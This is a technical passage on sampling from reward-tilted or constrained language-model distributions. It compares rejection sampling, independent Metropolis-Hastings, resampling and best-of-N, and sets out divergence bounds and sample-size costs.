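So far, each output has used N fresh candidates. Traditionally, one Markov chain keeps running and produces many outputs. It needs only one burn-in, the early steps discarded because the chain has not yet approached its target. After that, each new candidate gives one output, which is another copy of the current text if the chain rejects the candidate.

Heavy texts cause the longest runs of copies. When the current text has the largest weight β, the chain accepts the next candidate with probability Z/β. That candidate can be the same text again, so the chain stays at the text for at least β/Z steps on average, which is the number of draws that exact rejection needs for one output. For D on the menu, β/Z is 3.8, but the chain leaves D with probability 0.2125 at each step, so it stays for 4.7 steps on average. In the one-in-10,000 example, the average stay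 is about 6,900 steps if there are many different rare texts. A chain of 1,000 steps in that example will usually miss the rare texts, in which case it accepts every candidate and appears to be working perfectly. If it finds one, it will probably repeat that text until the end of the run.

The two standard remedies for repeated outputs are thinning and restarting. Thinning keeps only every tenth or every thousandth output, which reduces the number of copies but doesn't remove them all when a text repeats for longer than the gap between kept outputs. Restarting runs a new chain for each output and returns only its last text, so the outputs are independent and the theorem about IMH and resampling applies to them. But each chain can use only its own candidates to get close to the target.

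Eikema and colleagues tested both on the earlier biography task, in which all biographies must be about scientists and half about women. They also tried chains that edit a text by inserting, deleting or replacing one token at a time, using BERT, an older language model, to propose the new tokens. The outputs below are 1,000 texts from each method, all using the same fine-tuned proposal. The number of draws per output excludes a burn-in of 1,000 steps for a single chain and counts edits for the local-edit chains.

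| Method | Draws per output | About women | About scientists | Unique texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal alone | 1 | 28.1% | 69.2% | 100% |
| Local edits, one chain | 10 | 37.5% | 32.2% | 23.4% |
| Local edits, restarted | 10 | 26.3% | 68.4% | 100% |
| IMH, one chain | 10 | 55.0% | 100% | 58.0% |
| IMH, restarted | 10 | 41.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| QRS | 10 | 44.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Local edits, one chain | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 0.1% |
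| Local edits, restarted | 1,000 | 26.6% | 68.2% | 100% |
| IMH, one chain | 1,000 | 51.5% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| IMH, restarted | 1,000 | 48.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| QRS | 1,000 | 49.3% | 99.8% | 100% |

The local-edit chains performed poorly. One produced the same text 1,000 times, despite 1,000 attempted edits between outputs. Restarting the chain from a fresh proposal draw avoided the repetition, but the shares of women and scientists stayed close to those in the proposal distribution. On a second task, generating texts that contain "amazing", Eikema and colleagues sometimes proposed the word itself to help the chains satisfy the constraint. One chain inserted it during burn-in and then never changed again. A single-token edit rarely leads to another fluent text that also satisfies the constraint, so the chain rejects nearly every proposal.

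QRS and IMH are much closer to each other than either is to the local-edit chains. They differ most clearly in how often they repeat texts. With ten draws per output, only 58% of the single IMH chain's outputs were unique on the biographies, and 63% on the "amazing" task. Women were the subjects of 55% of the chain's biographies, above the 50% target, possibly because the repeated texts leave far fewer than 1,000 independent samples.

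At ten draws per output, QRS came 2.7 percentage points closer than restarted IMH to the required share of women. The difference may be noise, because the IMH figures come from a single run and a share based on 1,000 texts has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. At 1,000 draws the two are indistinguishable. These shares also only partly measure the distance from the target. As Eikema and colleagues point out, a sampler that alternates between two fluent sentences about scientists, one of them about a woman, would match the required shares exactly but diverge greatly from the target. They could estimate the divergence for QRS but not for the chains.

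### Slow chains and a theorem in their favour

Kim and colleagues found a much larger gap between QRS and IMH. They tested the "amazing" constraint on Gemma-2B and deliberately chose a fairly poor proposal. Plain filtering, which discards every draw without the word, left a KL divergence of about 2 nats from the target. They could not compute the divergence for IMH directly, so they sorted 1,000 outputs into ten bins by the position of "amazing" and compared the bin frequencies. Halving this binned divergence took 1.36 times as much compute as plain filtering with QRS and 10 times as much with IMH. Cutting it to a tenth took almost 10 times as much with QRS and 50 times as much with IMH.

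The constraint accounts for part of the compute, because each step of the chain needs a valid candidate and so takes at least as much compute as a full run of plain filtering. The binned figures are a lower bound on the true divergence, because binning ignores every other difference between texts with "amazing" in the same place. The figures come from one constraint and one deliberately weak proposal, so the exact multiples would probably change with a better proposal.

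The theorem compares IMH only with resampling, so none of this contradicts it. IMH and resampling both choose from a fixed number of candidates, whereas QRS keeps drawing until it accepts one, so it can stop immediately when the first draw is heavy and continue when the early ones are light. As shown earlier, QRS has the smallest possible TVD for its average number of draws. In the menu example, its TVD is 0.085 with an average of 2.1 draws, while that of IMH is 0.101 with exactly three. The theorem also implies that resampling, given the same valid candidates as IMH in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, would have ended no closer to the full target distribution.

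Another reason the repeated texts are compatible with the theorem is that it covers only the distribution of one output from N fresh candidates, not the similarity between successive outputs of one long chain. A chain can have nearly the right distribution at every step and still return the same text many times in a row.

The advantage of QRS depends on having a suitable cap. When only one answer to a new prompt is needed and all N candidates are generated at once, QRS can accept several texts or none. IMH has no cap to set and always returns exactly one text, so it is the more natural choice in that case.

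## Measuring divergence when output probabilities are unknown

The error of IMH and importance resampling is harder to measure than that of QRS. KL divergence and TVD both depend on the probability that a sampler returns a given text, and only QRS has a simple formula for it. For resampling from N candidates, this probability is

p_N(x) = q(x) · N · E[w(x)/(w(x) + W)],

where W is the total weight of the other N − 1 candidates and E averages over everything those candidates could be. With two candidates from the four-response menu, the other candidate has only four possible values, and averaging over them gives D a probability of 0.05 × 1.62 = 0.081. For 100-token texts, the average runs over every possible set of N − 1 texts. IMH has the same problem, with the chain's chance of ending at x in place of the fraction.

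### Distance from the target and distance from the base model

Several divergences can still be estimated or bounded from the importance weights, but they compare different pairs of distributions. Resampling from two menu candidates gives an output distribution p_2 with KL(p_2‖a) = 0.033 nats from the base model and KL(p_2‖p) = 0.093 nats from the target. With more candidates, the divergence from the base model grows towards 0.248 and the divergence from the target shrinks towards zero. A program that returned the base model's first draw would have zero divergence from the base model but a divergence of 0.222 from the target.

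Eikema and colleagues tracked the divergence of QRS from both the target and the base model on the biographies of scientists. As the divergence from the target fell towards zero, the divergence from the base model first rose steeply, then fell a little and levelled off. A small divergence from the base model is therefore not evidence of accurate sampling.

### The entropy of the weights

Let s_i be candidate i's share of the total weight, w_i/(w₁ + … + w_N). The weight-entropy estimate is

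D̂ = s₁·log(N·s₁) + … + s_N·log(N·s_N),

which equals log N minus the entropy of the shares. It is zero when all the weights are equal and log N when one candidate has all the weight. For a pool containing A and C, the shares are 1/5 and 4/5, and D̂ is 0.193. Z cancels from the shares, so the estimate needs only the weights. Like the effective sample size, it measures how unevenly the weight is spread, but it also converges to KL(p‖q) as N grows.

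For a finite pool, the mean of D̂ can be too high or too low. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that it never exceeds KL(p‖q) by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any N. They assume that p and q give probability to the same texts and that KL(p‖q) is finite, but they allow unbounded weights. The proof writes the mean as a KL divergence between pools drawn from q and the same pools reweighted by N times the first candidate's share, then splits this divergence into two parts. The other N − 1 candidates contribute at most log(2N/(N + 1)), which is less than log 2. Given those candidates, the first contributes at most KL(p‖q), because dividing a weight by a total that includes it makes extreme weights less extreme.

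The true limit is probably well below log 2. The largest excess Phan and colleagues found was 0.142 nats, when the target is concentrated on a region that the proposal reaches 1% of the time. A search over a million random pairs of distributions on 256 outcomes produced nothing substantially larger.

There is no matching guarantee against estimates that are too low. D̂ can't exceed log N, which is 2.77 nats for 16 candidates, and its mean can be far below even that limit.

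### Bounds on the shift from the proposal

The mean of D̂ is also an upper bound on KL(p_N‖q), the divergence of the resampled output from the proposal. Choosing a candidate by weight and choosing one uniformly from the same pool give two joint distributions over the pool and the choice. The KL divergence of the first from the second is the mean of D̂. Keeping only the returned text discards information, which can't increase a KL divergence. The returned text has distribution p_N when chosen by weight and q when chosen uniformly, so KL(p_N‖q) is at most the mean of D̂.

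Phan and colleagues also prove that KL(p_N‖q) never exceeds KL(p‖q), so resampling never moves the output further from the proposal than the target is. When the proposal is the base model, this limits how much soft best-of-N can change the model's behaviour. When the proposal is a different model, the divergence from the base model has an additional term, the mean of log q(x)/a(x) over the outputs, which is easy to measure.

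An earlier guarantee, by Aminian and colleagues (2026), covers rewards between 0 and R. In the notation used here, it is

KL(p_N‖a) ≤ log[N/(1 + (N − 1)·exp(−λR))].

Phan and colleagues prove an upper bound on D̂ that holds for every pool. On the menu with two candidates, the bound is 0.575, while the mean of D̂ is 0.075 and the true value is 0.033. As N grows, the bound rises to λR = 2.08, although the output's distance from the base model never exceeds 0.248. The bound depends on the rewards only through their range, so it does not reflect how often the base model produces high-reward texts.

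They also compared the two bounds on a problem with only eight outcomes, so they could compute the output distribution exactly. They kept the base model and the reward range fixed and moved the high rewards from common outcomes to rare ones. The exact divergence changed a great deal and the mean of D̂ followed it closely, while the older guarantee stayed the same.

A lower bound on the same distance, KL(p_N‖q), requires extra samples. For each returned text y, averaging N·w(y)/(w(y) + W) over M fresh sets of N − 1 other candidates gives an unbiased estimate of p_N(y)/q(y), where W is the total weight of the candidates in a set. The logarithm of a noisy unbiased estimate is too low on average, so the mean logarithm over many returned texts is, in expectation, at most KL(p_N‖q).

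The lower bound is much noisier than the upper bound for the same amount of computation. With one auxiliary set per text on the menu, its mean is −0.016, which adds nothing to the fact that a KL divergence can't be negative. The mean approaches 0.033 as M grows. In Phan and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 outcomes and 64 candidates, the true shift was about 1.895 nats, the mean D̂ was about 1.969, and KL(p‖q) was 1.994.

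A user can estimate the mean of D̂ by averaging it over several independent pools. In tests, 16 pools were enough for a reliable upper bound, and the average over 64 pools stayed close to the true mean. Most of those tests used smooth distributions on 1,000 points, which are much easier to cover than the texts a language model can produce.

### Distance from the target, up to a constant

For single draws, the mean of log Ẑ is below log Z by exactly KL(q‖p), as the pilot estimates showed. For pools of N candidates, the mean is at most log Z − KL(p_N‖p). *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) derives this bound by comparing whole pools, with the chosen text marked, and then discarding the other candidates. On the menu with two candidates, the mean is 0.607 and the exact value is 0.649. The same bound holds for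 IMH with fresh candidates, because its output is at least as close to the target.

These figures don't give the divergence unless log Z is known. However, log Z is the same for every sampler with the same target, so a user can compare samplers on the same prompt. A higher figure for single draws means a smaller divergence. For larger pools, the figures are only bounds, so a small difference between samplers could come from how tight the bounds are. Comparing figures across prompts is meaningless because log Z changes with the prompt.

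Under a hard constraint, every candidate in a pool may break the rule, which makes Ẑ zero and its logarithm minus infinity. To avoid this, Loula and colleagues evaluate a sampler that restarts until some candidate has a positive weight. They average log Ẑ over the successful runs and add the logarithm of the success rate. For single draws from Gemma-2B under the "amazing" constraint, every success has weight 1 and the success rate is 0.0023, so the result is log 0.0023 = −6.07. This equals log Z because filtering the base model is exact.

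### A certificate of improvement

Subtracting the figure for single draws from the figure for N candidates removes log Z. What remains is

G = log(arithmetic mean of the weights) − log(geometric mean of the weights).

Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the mean of G is a lower bound on how much selecting from N candidates reduces the KL divergence from the sampler's output to the target. They call this bound a certificate and apply it to full answers from a language model. On the menu with two candidates, the mean of G is 0.087, while the true reduction is 0.129 for resampling and 0.153 for IMH. The certificate is the same for both methods, so it can't be used to tell which is better.

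The certificate also doesn't give an upper bound on the remaining divergence. In the earlier example where one text in 10,000 has reward 10, the mean of G for 16 candidates is about 0.01, but the output is still about 1.15 nats from the target. A nearly perfect proposal would also give a certificate near zero.

### Sorting outputs into bins

The binned comparison that Kim and colleagues made for the position of "amazing" does not require output probabilities. The same method works with any feature, but the KL divergence between the bin frequencies is only a lower bound on the full divergence.

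The feature we choose determines how much of the divergence we can measure. For resampling with two menu candidates, the full KL(p_2‖p) is 0.093. Binning A with B and C with D gives 0.073, and separating only D from the rest gives 0.047. A feature that is equally common in both distributions gives zero, however different they are otherwise.

The target's bin frequencies must come from either exact samples or weighted draws from the proposal. Sampling noise also raises the estimate. With ten bins, 1,000 outputs and known target frequencies, a perfect sampler would have an estimated KL divergence of about 9/2,000 = 0.0045 on average, so an estimate of that size is not evidence of an error. An empty bin can make the estimate infinite, whereas binned TVD is always finite. Kurennoy and colleagues used binned TVD on 23 small problems, and the estimate was lower for IMH than for resampling on all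 of them.

The table applies each measure to resampling with two candidates from the menu, where the true values are known.

| Measure | What it measures | Kind of figure | Value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of D̂ | Target's distance from proposal, KL(p‖q) | Estimate, at most log 2 too high | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| Mean of D̂ | Output's distance from proposal, KL(p_N‖q) | Upper bound | 0.075 | 0.033 |
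| Many auxiliary sets | Output's distance from proposal, KL(p_N‖q) | Lower bound | up to 0.033 | 0.033 |
| log Z − mean of log Ẑ | Output's distance from target, KL(p_N‖p) | Upper bound | 0.135 | 0.093 |
| Mean of G | Reduction in distance from target | Lower bound | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| Two bins, A–B and C–D | Output's distance from target, KL(p_N‖p) | Lower bound | 0.073 | 0.093 |

### Estimates that miss the same texts as the sampler

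The weight-based measures use draws from the same proposal as the sampler, so heavy text that the proposal rarely produces is usually missing from both the sampler's output and the estimate. In the one-in-10,000 example, most pools of 1,000 draws contain no rare text. D̂ and G are then both zero, as they would be for a perfect match, although the true KL(p‖q) is 5.7 nats and resampling from pools of this size leaves the output about 0.8 nats from the target. Even the mean of D̂ over many pools is only about 0.6.

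The guarantees still hold. D̂ is not too high, and it correctly indicates that the output has moved very little from the base model. But a small value does not show that the output is close to the target.

Some proposals can't produce certain texts. In their paraphrase experiment, Eikema and colleagues translated a sentence into German and back, sampling the return translation from the 30 likeliest tokens at each step. For three sentences, they estimated TVDs of 0.20, 0.42 and nearly 0. The target included any fluent sentence close enough in meaning, but the proposal couldn't produce paraphrases that needed a token outside those 30, so its samples give no information about them.

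As with estimates of Z, only a second proposal or exact target samples can reveal the gap. Bins help only if their target frequencies come from one of these sources, because frequencies estimated from the original weights have the same gap.

### Constraint and fluency scores

A constraint score compares the output and target distributions using two bins, valid and invalid. If every output is valid, the divergence between the binned distributions is zero, but the divergence among valid texts can have any size. For example, the earlier sampler alternates between two fluent, valid sentences. If the target gives each a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, which is plausible for 30 tokens, KL(output‖p) is 50 − log 2 ≈ 49.3 nats.

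Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They prompted Gemma-2B to include "amazing" and discarded the outputs that didn't, but the distribution of the accepted texts was still far from the target. "Amazing" appeared mostly near the beginning, whereas its position in target samples was fairly uniform. The accepted texts were also more alike. Their Self-BLEU, which measures shared five-word sequences, was 0.156, compared with 0.032 for target samples. In a second task, GPT-2 had to give stories with negative openings a positive ending. The prompted stories turned positive too early, and their Self-BLEU was 0.554, compared with 0.337 for the target.

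Task scores can still improve as the divergence falls. Loula and colleagues compared samplers on Python code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. Correcting the weights of a token-deleting sampler brought its output closer to the target and raised accuracy on database queries from 0.559 to 0.597. But they estimated the divergence on only one representative problem per domain, and accuracy also depends on the target. If the target favours wrong answers, a sampler further from it can score higher.

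### What to report

A reader can judge samples from IMH or resampling if the report gives:

- the target's formula, the proposal and any restrictions on its sampling, such as a temperature or a limit on the number of tokens
- the number of candidates, and whether each output used fresh candidates or came from one long chain
- every divergence with both distributions named in order, and whether the figure is an estimate, an upper bound or a lower bound
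- the distance from the target and the distance from the base model as separate figures
- the number of pools behind each average, with log N beside any weight-entropy estimate
- results for individual prompts, including the share of runs in which no candidate was valid
- a check with a second proposal or exact target samples, or a statement that there was none
- the share of unique texts, and the frequencies of a few features chosen in advance
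- constraint, fluency and task scores, labelled as measures of quality

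## How many samples a given KL divergence costs

The usual rule is that a sampler needs exp(KL(p‖q)) draws per output, where KL(p‖q) is the divergence from the target p to the proposal q. The rule is exact when the target is the base model filtered by a program and the proposal is the base model itself. For graded rewards it is only a rough guide, and some targets one nat from the proposal need hundreds of draws.

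### Filtering the base model

Under a binary constraint, KL(p‖a) is −log Z, because log p(x)/a(x) has that value for every valid text. Z is also the acceptance rate, so

KL(p‖a) = −log(acceptance rate).

The mean number of draws per output, 1/Z, is therefore exactly exp(KL(p‖a)). This assumes only that the base model can produce at least one valid text. For "amazing" on Gemma-2B, the acceptance rate is 0.0023, which gives 6.07 nats and 435 draws. In the story-ending task of Kim and colleagues, the rate is 0.005, which gives 5.3 nats and 200 draws. If two constraints are independent under the base model, their rates multiply and their divergences add, so two that each hold 1% of the time have a combined divergence of 9.2 nats and need 10,000 draws.

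With any other proposal q, the divergence splits into two parts. Let A be the share of q's texts that are valid, and let q′ be the distribution of those valid texts. Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q′) − log A.

KL(p‖q) is the sum of −log A and KL(p‖q′), the error that remains after filtering. The mean number of draws, 1/A, is therefore at most exp(KL(p‖q)). For the sampler that forces "amazing" into the last position, −log A is zero, so all 6.06 nats are error.

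### Graded rewards

With a reward tilt, log p(x)/q(x) varies from text to text. Exact rejection takes β/Z draws on average, which equals the largest value of p(x)/q(x) when β is the smallest valid cap. KL(p‖q) is the average of log p(x)/q(x) over texts from the target. The difference is modest on the four-response menu, where exact rejection takes 3.8 draws on average and exp(KL(p‖q)) = exp(0.248) = 1.3.

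Exact rejection needs an enormous number of draws for longer texts. In the earlier example of 100 coin flips, fair under the proposal and 70% heads under the target, we can treat the flips as a text of 100 tokens and the fair coin as the base model. The target is then a tilt by the number of heads with λ = log(7/3). The text with the largest weight is 100 heads. Its target probability is 1.4¹⁰⁰ times its base probability, so exact rejection takes about 410 trillion draws per output, even though the target produces this text with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. By comparison, the KL divergence is 8.2 nats, and exp(8.2) is about 3,700.

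Chatterjee and Diaconis prove how exp(KL) governs importance sampling. Let L be log p(x)/q(x) for a text x drawn from the target, so that the mean of L is KL(p‖q). For a sample of n = exp(KL + t) draws, with t ≥ 0, the mean absolute relative error of Ẑ is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2·√(probability that L exceeds KL + t/2).

For a smaller sample of n = exp(KL − t) draws, the chance that Ẑ reaches even half of Z is at most

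e^(−t/2) + 2·(probability that L is at most KL − t/2).

They prove much the same result for averages that divide by the sum of the weights, the form needed when Z is unknown.

Both bounds depend on how far L deviates from its mean. If the deviation is small compared with the KL divergence, about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient on a logarithmic scale. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis give only this threshold in their abstract and state a more precise result in their theorem. The logarithmic scale also leaves out large factors. Reducing e^(−t/4) to 5% takes t = 12, or about 160,000 times exp(KL) draws, although Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their bounds may not be tight.

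The earlier formula gives the smallest TVD that direct sampling can reach on the coin text with a mean of m draws per output. At m = 3,700, which is about exp(KL), this minimum is 0.40. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 220,000 draws, or 60 times exp(KL). A factor of 60 is 4.1 nats, which is an ordinary fluctuation here because the standard deviation of L is 3.9 nats.

Planning from the variance of the weights gives a different sample size. The relative second moment, E[w²]/Z², is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, so it takes roughly that many draws to bring the relative standard error of Ẑ down to 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis use binomial examples like this one to show that a sample size based on the variance can be far larger than good accuracy requires.

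The table gives exp(KL) for four values of the KL divergence. The third column gives the acceptance rate of a constraint with the same divergence. The last column comes from an unfavourable target described below.

| KL(p‖q), nats | exp(KL) draws | Equivalent acceptance rate | Draws for a TVD of 0.1, unfavourable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 37% | 181 |
| 3 | 20 | 5% | 4 million |
| 6 | 403 | 0.25% | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
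| 10 | 22,026 | 0.0045% | 6 × 10²¹ |

### Target probability above the cap

The exp(KL) rule fails in the earlier example, where one text in 10,000 has reward 10. The KL divergence there is 5.7 nats, so the rule gives about 300 draws per output, but that many draws leave a TVD of at least 0.66. The KL divergence is the average of L over two groups of texts. The rare ones, with 69% of the target's probability, have L = 8.8, and the ordinary ones have L = −1.2, so no text has a value near the average.

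Block and Polyanskiy work out what a given KL divergence guarantees when nothing else is known about the weights. They use the cruder sampler described earlier, which rejects every text whose ratio p(x)/q(x) is above a cap M. With about M·log(1/ε) draws, the chance of accepting nothing is about ε. The remaining error is the target's probability of producing a text above the cap, so the number of draws needed depends on how high M must be to make that probability small.

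A KL divergence limits the lost mass only weakly. If a fraction ε of the target's probability is on texts where L = log p(x)/q(x) exceeds log M, those texts contribute at least ε·log M to the mean of L, which is the KL divergence. Apart from a small correction for texts with negative L, log M can be at most KL/ε. The cap that guarantees a lost mass of at most ε is therefore about exp(KL/ε), not exp(KL). Block and Polyanskiy's precise bound on the lost mass is 2·KL/log(M/2), for M above 2.

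They also show that the 1/ε in the exponent is unavoidable. For example, suppose the target gives one response with probability 0.2, the proposal gives it with probability 1 in 1,810, and both put their remaining probability on a second response. The KL divergence is then 1 nat. A sampler that makes n draws returns the first response with probability at most n/1,810, so it needs at least 181 draws to come within 0.1 of the target. The last column of the table repeats this construction with progressively lower proposal probabilities, keeping the target's probability at 0.2. In general, for any ε up to 1/4 and any limit on the KL divergence above about 0.31 nats, some pair of distributions within that limit needs at least ½·exp(limit/(2ε)) draws.

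Stronger assumptions about the weights reduce the number of draws needed. If the relative second moment E[w²]/Z² is bounded, the number grows only in proportion to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. If the largest weight is bounded, the number grows as log(1/ε). A bound on the TVD between p and q does not guarantee that any number of draws is enough, because the target could put that much probability on texts that the proposal never produces. With a reliable pilot sample, a user can estimate the lost mass directly from the weights instead of relying on these worst-case bounds.

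Huang and colleagues use the same analysis to ask how many candidates best-of-N needs to obtain nearly as much reward as a better distribution, which they call the comparator. Given the same candidates, best-of-N's reward is at least as high as that of any other selection rule, including a rejection sampler that targets the comparator. If that sampler's output is within a TVD of ε of the comparator, and rewards lie between 0 and R, best-of-N's mean reward is at most R·ε below the comparator's.

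The menu illustrates the argument, with the tilted target as the comparator. IMH with four candidates is within 0.063 of the target, whose mean reward is 1.43, so best-of-4 must have a mean reward of at least 1.43 − 3 × 0.063 = 1.24. Its actual mean is 1.71. The guarantee covers only reward and does not limit how far best-of-4 is from the target.

How fast the shortfall shrinks depends on how well the base model's draws are assumed to cover the comparator's texts. If only the relative second moment is bounded, by C, the shortfall falls roughly as R·C/N. If the largest ratio of comparator to base probability is bounded, by C∞, it falls as R·exp(−N/C∞). The exponential rate is faster at large N, but C∞ can be exponentially large when C is small. For the coin text, C∞ is 410 trillion and C is 2.8 million. Both results also include a penalty, growing with N, for errors in the reward model.

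### How far N candidates can move the output

We can also read the relation in reverse and ask how far from the base model a budget of N candidates can take the output. For best-of-N,

KL(best-of-N‖a) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

With N = 16, the limit is 1.84 nats. With 64 it is 3.17, and with 1,000 it is 5.91.

We can derive the formula by ranking the base model's texts by reward, with ranks u between 0 and 1, so that a random draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The highest rank among N independent draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence from that density to the uniform one is log N plus (N − 1) times the mean of log u under that density. This mean is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

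A real text has nonzero probability, so it occupies an interval in the ranking, but this calculation treats it as a single point. On the menu, D occupies the ranks from 0.95 to 1. With 16 candidates, the density of the winning rank rises from 7.4 to 16 over that interval. An observer who sees only the output "D" cannot tell which rank within the interval won, so the output's probability ratio is the average density over the interval, 11.2. Averaging within intervals can only lower a KL divergence, and the true value for best-of-16 on the menu is 1.70 nats. As N grows, the true value levels off at log 20 = 3.00, the divergence of always answering D, while the formula keeps growing.

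Ties make the bound even looser. If all answers to a prompt have the same reward and the program breaks ties at random, best-of-N returns an ordinary sample from the base model, so the KL divergence is zero. If the reward is pass or fail and half the base model's answers pass, best-of-16 is almost the same as filtering out the failing answers, which gives a divergence of about log 2 = 0.69 nats.

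*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* lists several earlier papers that treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound and calculates the gap interval by interval. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), that proof assumes finitely many outputs with distinct rewards, and later work by Youssef Mroueh removes the distinctness assumption. The bound is close to exact when a reward model gives distinct scores to long answers, each with a tiny probability.

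The bound's formula comes from best-of-N, but the bound applies to every rule that returns one of N independent draws from the base model. Kurennoy and colleagues observe that such a rule can return a text from a set S only if at least one draw falls in S, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − a(S))^N. When ranks are continuous, best-of-N reaches this limit for every set of texts ranked above a given threshold. No other rule can concentrate its output more, so none can have a larger KL divergence from the base model.

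A rule limited to N draws can therefore match a target k nats from the base model only if log N − (N − 1)/N is at least k, so N must be at least about exp(k + 1). For "amazing", that is about 1,180 draws, compared with a mean of 435 when the program can keep drawing until it succeeds. Even 1,180 draws are not enough for an exact match, because about one batch in 15 of that size contains no valid text.

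Best-of-N can also have the same KL divergence from the base model as a reward tilt without being the same distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, if independent draws always have distinct rewards, the two distributions are identical if and only if rewards have a maximum and the base model's shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. If the mean shortfall is 1, best-of-16 equals the tilt with λ = 15. Because text is discrete, best-of-N can only approximate the tilt in practice. With d equally likely responses and rewards chosen to approximate the exponential distribution, the KL divergence from best-of-N to the tilt is about N/(8(N − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for N = 10 and d = 100.

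### The critical budget and the length of the text

Kurennoy and colleagues prove in their October 2026 paper that no rule for choosing among the candidates can avoid the exp(KL) sample requirement once texts are long enough for the weights to vary widely.

Their theorem covers a sequence of problems, such as the same task with longer and longer texts. In each problem, L = log p(x)/q(x) has a typical value d and a spread s. The theorem assumes that s grows without limit and that (L − d)/s settles into a fixed distribution, which for sums of many small contributions is usually the normal distribution. Now let the number of candidates N grow so that

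log N = d + b·s

for a fixed number b. The smallest TVD that any selection rule can reach then tends to the probability that (L − d)/s exceeds b. In the normal case it is 0.5 at b = 0, where N is exp(d), and 0.1 at b = 1.28. The rule may know the target and proposal completely and still do no better. IMH and importance resampling both reach the limit without that knowledge, so the difference between them vanishes in this regime.

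The proof again uses lost mass. Texts with L above log N have a target probability more than N times their proposal probability. Because the spread is so large, nearly all the target's probability above log N belongs to texts with L far above it, and N draws almost never contain one of these texts. Any rule therefore loses nearly all of that probability. Below log N, the draws cover the target well enough for IMH or resampling to recover it.

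A related bound holds for any text length and needs no assumption about the spread. For any threshold τ, every rule has a TVD of at least

(target's probability that L ≥ τ) − N·e^(−τ).

For the coin text, with τ = 8.23, the target's probability is 0.55. With 370 candidates, a tenth of exp(KL), the TVD is therefore at least 0.45.

For the coin text, d = 8.2 and s = 3.9, so the theorem's limit suggests a TVD of 0.5 at 3,700 draws and a TVD of 0.1 at about 540,000. For a sampler that may vary its number of draws around the mean, the true TVD at 3,700 draws is 0.40, and reaching a TVD of 0.1 takes about 220,000 draws. At 100 tokens, a realistic length, the limit is already correct to within a factor of about 2.5, which is small compared with the difference between 3,700 and 410 trillion.

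The exponential growth with length comes from d. If every token adds the same divergence, d is proportional to length, so doubling the length squares exp(KL). The coin text needs 3,700 draws at 100 flips and 14 million at 200. Kurennoy and colleagues give an example in which a decoder combines two specialist models. In each two-token segment it should choose between two branches with equal probability, but it picks one of them with probability 5/8. Each segment adds only 0.032 nats, but a text of 300 independent segments, or 600 tokens, is 9.7 nats from the target, and exp(9.7) is about 16,000. The spread grows as the square root of the length, so it matters less relative to d as the text gets longer.

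The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the text when rewards add up along it, when each part must satisfy its own constraint, or when the proposal and base model differ slightly at every token. If instead a single reward between 0 and R covers the whole answer and the proposal is the base model, p(x)/a(x) never exceeds exp(λR), so the KL divergence is at most λR regardless of length. A requirement to include a word somewhere can even become easier to meet in a longer text.

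Two distributions can be close per token and still be easy to tell apart over whole texts. Balasundaram and Rameshwar study texts of m tokens from a Markov model, with a reward that sums scores for neighbouring tokens. They compare the tilt whose KL divergence from the base model is m·δ with best-of-N for N = exp(m·δ), and prove that the KL divergence between the two, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows. The total divergence between them can still grow, but more slowly than m. Because N equals the exponential of the tilt's divergence from the base model, the critical-budget theorem implies that the TVD between best-of-N and the tilt cannot fall below about 0.5 if the total reward's spread also grows with length.

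The theorem is so restrictive because it requires every candidate to be a complete, independent text from one fixed proposal. A program that applied rejection to each flip of the coin text separately would need 1.4 draws per flip, or 140 flips for an exact sample of 100 tokens. This works because the flips are independent and the reward is a sum, so each token's target probability can be computed in advance. That is rarely possible with language models, but a proposal closer to the target lowers d, and rejecting unfinished texts removes the requirement that candidates be complete.

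## Lowering the cost with a better proposal

Rejecting, resampling and running chains all share one lower limit on cost, and only a different proposal can move it. As shown earlier, a program that makes m draws from q on average returns any text x with probability at most m·q(x). Let r be the distribution of its outputs. Splitting log p(x)/q(x) into log p(x)/r(x) plus log r(x)/q(x), and averaging over texts from the target, gives

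KL(p‖q) ≤ KL(p‖r) + log m.

The right side is the error of the output plus the logarithm of the number of draws it takes. With Gemma-2B as the proposal for "amazing", the left side is 6.07 nats. A program that makes ten draws per output therefore has an error of at least 6.07 − 2.30 = 3.77 nats, whichever rule it uses to choose among them. Getting a lower error with ten draws requires a proposal with a smaller KL(p‖q).

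### Where proposals come from

The base model needs no preparation, and a bounded constraint or reward factor gives it a known cap.

A prompted proposal is the base model with an instruction or leading phrase placed before the text. Here q(x) is the probability of x after the prompt and a(x) is its probability without the prompt, so weighting a candidate takes a second pass through the same network. The user only needs to find a wording that works. Prompting can't make any of the target's texts impossible, because the softmax still gives every token some probability, but it can make some of them very rare.

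A fitted proposal is a copy of the base model trained towards one target. It needs training samples and usually has to be retrained when the target changes. Kim and colleagues point out that training can minimise KL(p‖q) directly, whereas prompting does not optimise it. The proposal can be trained on the base model's valid texts, but these are scarce when the constraint is hard to satisfy. For example, only about 1,800 of 800,000 draws from Gemma-2B contain "amazing". If the proposal instead trains on its own valid draws, it produces more of them as it improves. Kruszewski and colleagues add that this avoids reusing a finite pool of texts, which the model could overfit.

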